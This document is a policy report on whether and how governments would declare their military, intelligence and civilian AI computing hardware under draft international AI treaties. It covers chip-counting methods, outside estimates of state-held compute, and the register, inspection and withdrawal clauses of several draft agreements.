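# Declaring Government and Military AI Computing Under International Agreements

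## What a declaration does, and why government computing is the hard case

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement to other states or an international body of what it holds, where, and in what quantity. States have declared warships, missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Researchers now propose declaring the computing hardware behind artificial intelligence, so that governments could agree on limits to AI development and check whether others keep them. Most governance proposals so far have dealt with civilian AI, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. But ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies also use this hardware, and it is unsettled whether they should have to declare it and how much they should have to disclose.

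No AI agreement in force requires states to declare their government or military AI computing. The latest understanding on military AI between the United States and China dates from November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and mentions no declaration of chips or data centers. Neither side has explained how even this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September the two leaders had agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Ten states, including the US, the UK and Japan, signed a San Francisco Declaration in November,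 but according to Combs (*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026), its purpose is to combat unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology, which is different from listing one's own stock. Washington sees no need for global controls on AI, while Beijing does not oppose oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Existing AI agreements also tend to exclude defense and intelligence. Evidence about a duty to declare therefore comes from draft treaties and older arms control, though chips resemble missiles only in some respects.

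### Chips, clusters and the unit for counting them

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are familiar examples. A server holds several chips, often eight, and a cluster is a set of servers linked by fast cables so that they can work on one job. An AI data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes clusters from data centers because a state could hide a cluster inside a known data center.

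AI development also needs data, algorithms and electricity, but treaty designers settled on chips because they are physical objects and frontier work needs thousands of them. Electricity has too many other uses, as Baker and colleagues note, and stored data or algorithms take up very little space. Chips are also expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

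Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. This concentration may not last. Bessent said China is trying to build its own chip supply, though it is probably many years behind. A state that makes its own chips can supply its army without leaving a foreign sales record.

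Outsiders can already do part of the counting. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Its catalog of sites covered only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI deliberately focused on large facilities, so a determined search would find more, but a declaration would still have to fill the gap between knowing who bought a chip and knowing where it is.

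Chips differ greatly in speed, which makes a bare count of them nearly useless. Scher and colleagues therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Underneath lies a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. To convert a national stock to H100 equivalents, one adds up the TPP of every chip and divides by 15,824. A thousand chips with half the speed of an H100 would count as 500 H100s. The formula includes bit length because chips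 usually run faster on shorter numbers. A chip that doubles its speed when it goes from 16 bits to 8 has the same TPP at both lengths. The formula ignores memory and the links between chips, which also matter for training, though Scher and colleagues judge that they matter less than speed.

An agreement must then set the cluster size at which the duty applies. Scher and colleagues set it just above 16 H100-equivalents, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a covered cluster. Baker and colleagues focus on clusters of thousands of chips. The choice mostly affects paperwork for a company, but for an army it determines whether the duty covers a few servers at an air base or only its largest installations.

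### Four steps and three functions

Every declaration regime has to define the items it covers, declare a baseline, update it, and check it. The START treaties on American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces did so, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party has 120 days from entry into force to submit a register of its covered clusters. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties submit a new register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before they move chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The draft provides for on-site inspections, including challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a site it suspects. Its drafters describe their numbers as best guesses.

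Checking a declaration involves two separate problems, because it can be inaccurate about the sites it lists and it can omit sites altogether. States under nonproliferation treaties declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it on site. But the earlier inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections before governments strengthened the rules.

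The second problem is worse with state-owned chips. When a company hides a cluster, its government can compel reporting, go through sales records, interview technicians and send in the police. Scher and colleagues rely on these powers to find the smaller sites, but they concede that the method may fail where a country purposefully undermines its own search. This is the situation when a government conceals its own chips, because the authority that would investigate is under that government's control.

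What a state should put in a declaration depends on what the other parties want it for. One purpose is reassurance. Without information, each side has to guess at the other's holdings, and cautious planners guess high. Harack and colleagues explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They say cooperation can last over repeated rounds only if each player can find out whether the other has cheated. States also use looser confidence-building measures, which Harack and colleagues say are not meant to be verifiable at all. Declarations don't always reassure, since an honest figure will alarm a rival that expected a smaller one.

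A declaration can also supply the baseline for a limit, since any cap or reduction needs a starting figure. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships with tonnages and agreed to notify one another when they replaced a vessel. The baseline also has a legal effect that is important for secret computing. Once all covered clusters must be on the register, an unlisted cluster is itself a violation, and the accuser does not have to prove what the chips were doing, which would usually be hopeless for a military site.

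Finally, a declaration gives inspectors the locations of the sites they need to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, and it could hardly do so without a list. Koopmanschap and Barten expect AI controls to start the same way, with declarations at entry covering most existing capacity and detection dealing with whatever remains hidden. However, an air force could also use such a list to plan strikes.

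### The dilemma of inclusion

If an agreement leaves out state compute, a government can move prohibited work there. State compute means the chips and data centers that a government, military or intelligence agency owns, or that a contractor runs for its exclusive use. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, which they calculate would take 16 H100s two years. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take a little over a day. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold above which satellites reliably detect a data center at roughly that size, 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing 10 megawatts. One exempt site just large enough to be detected could therefore complete a prohibited run nearly every day, and detecting it would not help because the site would be lawful.

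Researchers have studied how a state might conceal undeclared facilities, which they call "dark compute". *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether such facilities could be placed under the sea. An exemption for government computing would make concealment unnecessary, since the government could reassign an ordinary building to its defense ministry. The exemption would also make companies' declarations less useful. If every chip must be on someone's register, other parties can compare the registers with production records and ask about the difference, but a government with exempt chips could always say that the missing ones are its own.

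If the agreement instead includes state compute, each government tells its rivals how much computing power its forces have and where a strike could destroy it. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and they expect verification to be dramatically harder in military and intelligence work than in civilian AI. How much a declared total would reveal depends on how closely military strength follows computing power, which nobody has established. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that increases in compute track specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally, and calls for infrastructure to monitor military compute across countries. If the hypothesis is right, military declarations would be more useful to the other parties, and each state would be more reluctant to make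 them for the same reason.

Baker and colleagues respond to the worry about exposure by separating declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Declarations of use would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training code, which a competitor could exploit directly. Declarations of ownership cover clusters and data centers, and reveal much less. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use ownership declarations to pick military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker had made the same comparison in 2023, adding that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities.

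The precedent shows that hostile governments can accept this kind of exposure, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept it for chips. Each superpower could answer an attack on its declared bases with nuclear weapons, while a state that declares a large data center may have no comparable deterrent. Baker also thought states were less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security remained a low priority. In their draft, Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared facilities partly because the chips would then be easier to disable if a party kept violating the agreement, and a general staff could reasonably object to that.

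### Four kinds of holding

The dilemma is sharper for some government computers than for others. Civilian agencies run computers for purposes such as weather forecasting and public research. The existence of these machines is rarely secret, so declaring them does little harm. But the same chips can be used to train a military model a month later. If an agreement covered civilian computers and exempted military ones, governments would have a reason to relabel civilian computers as military.

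For military holdings, the sensitive facts are how much computing a military has and where it is. The duty to declare would apply mainly to data centers, since the processor in a drone or a missile is far too small to count as a cluster. This makes verification more feasible. Harack and colleagues judge that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable, while rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain verifiable only to a limited extent.

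Even the existence of an intelligence agency's site may be secret, and so may the agency's link to the building. A national total that combined the agency's chips with everyone else's would keep these facts hidden, but a list of sites would reveal them, even if it left out the work done there.

The hardest kind of government computing to define is commercial cloud reserved for government. The company owns the chips but the agency has exclusive use of them, so the duty to declare falls on the company under an ownership rule and on the agency under a use rule. Baker and colleagues would require both owners and users to declare. The data center may also be in another country. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers that rent out computing power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state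 is responsible for clusters within its own jurisdiction, so a cluster rented by another country's ministry would appear on the host state's register. Because the required entries do not include the customer, the register would not change if a defense ministry took over a commercial cluster under a two-month contract, and only monitoring what the chips were doing could reveal it.

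## What is publicly known about government and military AI computing

No public inventory lists government AI chips separately. Outsiders have estimates of companies' holdings, customs data, a catalog of large data centers, lists of supercomputers and scattered procurement records. Some government machines appear in each of these sources, often under another organization's name.

### How outsiders count chips

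Epoch AI compiles the broadest inventory, which Koopmanschap and Barten drew on. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, mostly from company revenue and typical prices, and then divides the chips among owners using earnings statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures.

Outsiders can estimate a company's AI chips fairly precisely when it has to disclose information to investors. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported its chip count and electrical capacity for the end of 2023 and of 2024. Over that year it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or about 1,472 watts per chip, including the chip's share of surrounding equipment. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated that it had 852,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 811,000 to 866,000), after allowing for newer models and chips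 not yet installed. Defense ministries don't file investor reports, and estimates are much less precise where nobody discloses anything. Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China, for example, ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the world total as 20.2 million chips, but the figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents and roughly 25% of the world total, which puts the total near 20 million in that unit. Epoch AI also converts chips differently from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, comparing them by their speed on 8-bit numbers where they have an 8-bit mode. A chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 therefore counts for half as much as it would under the TPP formula at 16 bits. A government's honest declaration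 under one formula could seem to contradict an outside estimate made with the other.

The traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents appear to belong to seven American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 550,000 for xAI and the 852,000 for CoreWeave bring the total to 15.7 million. The "untraced" remainder belongs to all other owners, including some that Epoch AI can name but has not measured.

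These figures describe the end of 2025 and will go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The catalog of sites also now covers more than the earlier 15%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI listed more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide, which would imply a world total of about 44 million. But the list includes sites under construction, so the located share of chips that are running may be lower.

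### Where state-owned chips sit in the count

Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the seven companies. That would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Neither number is an estimate of what governments hold.

The "other" owners, outside both the seven companies and China, hold 3.36 million. Epoch AI believes that the most important of them are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. The group also includes firms that buy chips for their own use (Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025) and research organizations such as the US national laboratories, so it certainly contains some American government machines. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips did not come from the largest American buyers, so most of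 them must have come from this group. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would mean that about a fifth of the "other" chips are actually in China, despite what sales records suggest.

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that non-US governments support in their national interest. These projects made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations of the customers. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these chips, so the revenue figure doesn't show how much computing governments own. A ministry may have promoted or subsidized a project without having any right to the machines.

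If the estimates are about right, governments outside China cannot own much more than 3.36 million H100-equivalents outright, a sixth of the world total at the end of 2025, and they probably own far less. This figure does not limit how much they use, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer. A cluster that Amazon reserves for an intelligence agency is state compute, but Epoch AI counts it among Amazon's holdings. A good deal of state compute is therefore not in the untraced remainder.

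The inventory is even less detailed for China. Its "China" category covers every buyer in the mainland, and Epoch AI warns that it does not mean government ownership. The category includes all of Huawei's AI chips, because there is little sign of large sales abroad. Any chips bought by the Chinese army would be included in the category's 1.12 million H100-equivalents, but could not be distinguished from those bought by an internet company. Intelligence agencies may know more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another attempt to estimate the national total from outside, expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible figure of its own.

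### American and Chinese shares

The newest national figures come from customs records. These records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so they cross a border on the way to their users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. By number of chips, China's share is about 18%, but it depends more on weaker chips, partly because of US export controls.

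Epoch AI's ownership data gave a lower Chinese share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling explains much of the difference. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the official 1.12 million gives about 1.8 million, or nearly 9% of the world total. The datasets also differ because one counts chips by the country they go to and the other by the company that owns them, and an American company may build its data center abroad. The ownership data leave out foreign chips that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

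Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with Epoch AI's data on clusters up to July 2025, call the Chinese numbers lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Chips made in China also leave no import record, so analysts have to estimate domestic production separately. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. An error in that estimate would barely change China's national share, but it could be very large relative to whatever computing the Chinese armed forces own.

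The Chinese government publishes some figures on national computing capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers in 2023, and a national target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations per second) of 32-bit arithmetic for 2025. Nobody can convert the target into H100-equivalents without knowing which processors make up the total, and there is no separate figure for the government's share.

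A country's share of AI computing is also a poor guide to its government's share. Most of the American 72% belongs to companies that serve advertisers, office workers and chatbot users, and the Pentagon could hold more or less computing than its Chinese counterpart whatever the ratio between the two countries. The national ratio will still affect how each side bargains.

### What an estimate of a single site contains

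Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good example of what outsiders can learn about a large Chinese facility. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts in August 2026. Epoch AI followed the construction in satellite images and counted a building as running once its structure was complete and colored streaks in the images showed that its cooling fans were turning. It combined these observations with a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and the kinds of Huawei chips available at the time. For a building still under construction, it multiplied the reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported occupancy of server racks in the area, which it had also applied to the other buildings.

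By this method, Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026, and doubled again over the summer. It is still small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) finds that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

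Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger describes the buildings in detail but includes nothing about customers. Huawei owns the chips. If a military institute had exclusive use of one of the halls, the fans and the local government's building notices would look the same. A declaration that listed sites with their owners and capacities would give other states roughly what Epoch AI has already worked out for Horinger, with more accurate figures. Naming any exclusive government user would add new information.

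### The public sector's share of supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) sorts AI supercomputers by owner into private, public, and mixed groups. Public supercomputers belong to a government body or a university, and the mixed group includes private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%.

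The fall reflects how fast companies were buying and does not mean that governments were getting rid of machines. As an estimate of state compute, the 15% has errors in both directions. It includes universities, most of whose machines are not state compute in the sense used here. Companies also publish less about their systems than public owners do, so Pilz and colleagues think the true shift toward private ownership may be larger. But the data would miss a secret government cluster, and would count a company's cluster reserved for a government as private. Epoch AI's newer ownership data cannot be used to update the figure because they have no category for governments.

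### Why classified machines escape the lists

The Top500, the best-known public list of supercomputers, appears twice a year and relies on voluntary submissions. Owners run a standard test, solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submit their scores. Many companies don't submit scores for their AI clusters, and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep theirs off the list.

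China's entries on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which relies on voluntary submissions, fell from more than 220 in late 2019 to 63 in November 2024. Chinese operators never submitted Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, two machines thought to be among the fastest in the world, although a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, in 2021 for a calculation on the new Sunway system. The United States had put several Chinese supercomputing organizations on its export blacklist in 2019 and 2021, citing military uses, and many specialists believe that the operators stopped submitting machines to avoid further sanctions. A voluntary declaration of state computing would face the same problem if states expected rivals to use the entries against them.

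The US nuclear weapons laboratories, which belong to the Energy Department, are open by comparison. El Capitan, which cost about $600 million and is housed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took first place in the Top500 in November 2024. It was built for secret nuclear weapons simulations, but the laboratory has published the machine's location, supplier and chip type. It has around 44,000 AMD processors, each nearly as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so it amounts to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, about half of Horinger's total. The United States therefore already discloses most of what a facility-level declaration would cover for one of its most sensitive computing missions, although it does so voluntarily and can stop.

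Intelligence agencies disclose much less, and the public information is usually a dollar figure. In September 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, with high-performance computing for AI and data analysis. The company provides the computing as a service from a commercial data center. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s. But the money also has to pay for staff, buildings, electricity and ordinary servers, and prices will change over the decade, so we can estimate the scale of the computing only roughly from the contract.

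Cloud contracts are harder still to turn into chips:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Amazon a cloud contract worth a reported $600 million in 2013. In 2020 it chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for a successor and did not publish the value.
- The NSA picked Amazon in 2021 for a cloud project worth up to $10 billion. The award became public because Microsoft, which had lost, filed a protest.
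- The Defense Department signed agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 for cloud services at every level of classification, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion.

These figures are mostly ceilings, and actual spending can be far lower. They also cover storage, software and office work. None of the announcements gives a number of AI chips.

Amazon's plans give a better sense of the possible scale. In November 2025 the company said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government regions (groups of data centers it keeps separate from its commercial cloud). Epoch AI's estimate for a large site at Abilene, Texas, implies 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as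 much as Epoch AI's official figure for all Chinese customers at the end of 2025. The real number will be lower if the power also runs cooling and ordinary servers, and an unknown share of the computing will do unclassified work for civilian agencies. Still, Amazon's government regions could have more computing power than every government supercomputer on the public lists, and Epoch AI's method would count all of it as Amazon's.

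Evidence about the Chinese military's AI computing comes mostly from tenders, which are for very small quantities. Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University identified 97 individual AI chips in purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American-designed. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had continued to buy small batches of restricted Nvidia chips, in some tenders only a handful. These records show that the military buys AI chips, but its total computing power is unknown and could be much larger than the tenders suggest. Military units put small orders like these out to open tender, while a large classified cluster would more likely be bought through a closed purchase or a state-owned contractor.

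The table summarizes what is known about each kind of holding. Most of the reliable information is American, and the estimates describe capacity much better than they describe who uses it.

| Kind of holding | What is public | What outsiders estimate | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies and public research | Many US machines by name and site; China's count of 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023 | About 15% of AI supercomputer performance under public owners in 2025, universities included (Pilz and colleagues) | Smaller clusters; the capacity of Chinese machines that operators no longer submit to the Top500 |
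| Nuclear weapons laboratories | El Capitan's site, cost and chip type | About 44,000 H100-equivalents for El Capitan | The classified work itself; comparable Chinese machines |
| Armed forces | The Pentagon's $9 billion cloud ceiling; small Chinese purchases | No reliable total for either country | Number of chips, most sites, and how much is for exclusive military use |
| Intelligence agencies | The NSA's $2 billion computing contract; the names of the CIA's cloud suppliers | Only rough limits from contract sums | Number of chips, sites, and contracts that never became public |
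| Commercial cloud reserved for government | Amazon's plan for nearly 1.3 gigawatts | At most about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if AI chips filled all of it | The classified share; what has been built; Chinese equivalents |

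## How draft AI treaties and proposals treat government-owned chips

Outsiders can rarely tell who uses an AI chip, so other states would have to rely mainly on a government to report its own chips. Whether a treaty would require that reporting depends on the wording of a few clauses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would register every sizable cluster, with no exception for armed forces, but an earlier design, whose lead author is Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, would apply only to civilian AI.

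### A register without a military exemption

Under Article V of the treaty text by Scher and colleagues, each party must ensure that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement. This duty is the basis for the register. It depends on where the chips are, regardless of who owns them or what they are for. The text never explicitly says that a government must declare its own chips, but no other article excludes defense or intelligence, so on an ordinary reading an army's cluster goes on the register like any other.

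Several other passages support this reading. The definition of a covered cluster gives "every supercomputer" as an example, which would include El Capitan, the American machine for simulating nuclear weapons. Article IV requires reports on large training runs by "the Party" itself and by anyone in its jurisdiction. The drafters' notes list classified data among the sensitive material inspectors may come across in training data, and they explicitly discuss military and intelligence data centers. The list of activities that may get special permission for training includes self-driving vehicles and medical technology but not defense.

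A defense ministry's lawyers could still argue that the draft does not require governments to list secret installations. They could say that the notes are commentary, not treaty text, and that a government would never accept such a duty without express wording. This argument seems weak to us, given how often the word "all" appears, but a real treaty could prevent it by expressly including clusters that armed forces own or operate.

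The word "jurisdiction" is a more serious problem. The drafters model their challenge inspections on a passage in the Chemical Weapons Convention that covers any place under a state's "jurisdiction or control", but Article V mentions only jurisdiction. If the US Air Force ran a cluster at a base in Germany or Japan, the host country could say it has no authority over American equipment, while the United States could say the base is on foreign soil, giving each an excuse to leave the cluster to the other. The convention's wording would at least make clear that the state in control has a duty.

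The definition could also cover hardware that people wouldn't normally call a data center, because chips in the same place count together even if they aren't connected. If a drone's processor were a hundredth as fast as an H100, a depot storing more than 1,600 drones would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exclude processors built into weapons.

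### What else a declared military cluster would be subject to

Some consequences of declaring a cluster under this draft suit companies better than armies. Parties may not spread their chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can ask them to consolidate further. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of less than 1,000 H100-equivalents to move physically into larger monitored facilities. The owners would keep using their chips remotely, which the drafters don't consider onerous because cloud customers already work this way.

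Unlike a cloud customer, an intelligence agency may keep its most secret networks disconnected from everything else. Under this rule, it would have to connect such a network to a building that foreign inspectors visit. Armed forces also disperse equipment so that one strike can't destroy all of it. A military could find an order to relocate a small cluster harder to accept than having to register it.

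The draft also requires the technical body to approve every transfer of AI chips in advance, including transfers within a country. A party can make emergency transfers "for safety or security reasons" and report them afterward. An army at war would presumably rely on this exception constantly, and the draft has no test for what counts as an emergency. Declared facilities must be open to physical inspection. The drafters suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which could be difficult for a remote base and probably impossible for a ship at sea.

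A party that withdraws from the agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must either hand its covered clusters over to the control of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, or make them permanently inoperable. A government would therefore lose the military clusters it had declared but keep any it had left off the register. The rule is meant to stop states from using the agreement to build up computing power and then withdrawing, but it also gives cautious military planners a reason to under-declare from the start.

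Keeping AI chips away from other secrets could avoid some of the friction. In a 2024 report on verification mechanisms, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart advised against placing AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors could count chips without seeing anything else the host wants to hide. The later treaty draft has a related rule that parties try not to house AI chips with unrelated computers. The draft compares this to the first START treaty's ban on keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. Separation helps most where a military cluster was put on a secret base for convenience, and much less where an intelligence agency mainly wants to hide that the cluster exists.

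### Lighter inspection, but the same list

The draft's main concession to secrecy is in Article VII, which covers checks on how chips are used. The technical body would adapt its methods to how sensitive a site is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their large computers may have nothing to do with AI. They still think it necessary to verify that nobody uses these sites for dangerous AI work, but they admit that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if parties see them as unfair.

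This concession applies only to inspection. A secret site would still be registered like a commercial one, with its location and serial numbers, and its owner would negotiate afterward about who may enter. This order makes sense for verification, since inspectors can't agree on special rules for a building they don't know about. But the concession doesn't help an agency that wants to hide the building itself, because the location would already be in the register.

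It is also unclear how far the concession extends to training. Any training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. By the drafters' figures, 10,000 H100s reach that level in about 17 minutes, so nearly any serious training at a large military data center would need the rival power's approval. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and the technical body's staff would look at the training data under supervision. Article IV does not relax the requirement that inspectors be present at sensitive sites. Article VII permits less physical access at such sites, so it could be read as allowing remote approval. The two articles could equally be read as separate duties, in which case the inspectors would have to be in the building. We think the second reading is closer to the text, but any defense ministry would find it very hard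 to accept.

### Who would see the list

States would also care about who receives their declarations. Article X requires the technical body to protect state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, including registers, unfiltered to the United States and China. Declarations would therefore be confidential from everyone except the two states most likely to use a list of military sites against each other. The rationale is that each will want its own analysts to verify compliance, which is plausible given how little the two trust each other.

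Other countries would get worse terms. If France or India joined, its military register would go to the US and China, but it would have no general right to see theirs. The Executive Council, which initially consists of only those two countries, may share sensitive information with other parties it selects. Scher and colleagues accept that militarily strong states will join only if the agreement serves their security interests, and the one-way sharing of registers seems likely to be among the first terms they would want to change.

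A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a register with the same entries, deadlines and threshold. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its register goes to an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no clause passes all declarations on to two governments. The agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. The draft has no equivalent rule for the register, so parties could disagree about whether the agency may share it.

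The two texts also differ on how to handle a state suspected of leaving a military cluster off its register. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so as long as the council has two members, either can block an inspection of its own bases. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires only a majority of the council and gives the permanent members no veto. This makes it stricter on paper, because a duty to declare military clusters is weaker if the declaring state can also refuse the inspection. It is unclear whether either superpower would sign it. Its annotations acknowledge that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, and both texts are meant as illustrations.

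### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the full register at once. An appendix describes one route to it, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first stage, the US and China, perhaps with other states, would begin to track AI hardware and research and make "limited declarations" of the results. The appendix doesn't specify what these declarations would contain.

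In the more concrete second stage, the US and China would confidentially tell each other once a year about their "high-consequence AI systems". For each system, they would disclose its purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of the data centers, but not the model weights or algorithms. Other states could voluntarily report how many data centers and large models they have above an agreed size, which is close to an aggregate declaration. Stage three would include tests of verification methods and negotiations on binding limits, and the full agreement would follow in stage four.

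The appendix does not mention government or military systems in stage two. A natural reading would include systems that help plan military operations, since they are among the most consequential uses of AI. But nobody has defined which systems count as high-consequence, and in a confidence-building exercise each side would probably decide for itself what to list. A government could then disclose only its companies' largest models without breaking any rule. We expect this would happen at first, unless the two sides agreed on a definition.

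Stage two is also more intrusive than the final register in one respect, because its yearly disclosure includes what each system is for and what it can do, while the register lists only hardware. Baker and colleagues recommended separating declarations of ownership from declarations of use because declarations of use reveal more. For military computing, it might be easier to start with hardware alone, for example a national total, and add purpose and capabilities later.

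The timetable for the full agreement also has a gap. Article V allows 120 days for the register. A separate appendix on locating chips has authorities monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but it allows two years for the smallest covered clusters. Probably, owners would have to report within the first few months, and authorities would spend the rest of the two years searching for clusters that nobody reported. A government shouldn't need two years to find its own chips, but it might need more than 120 days if its agencies keep secrets from one another and no single office has a complete inventory.

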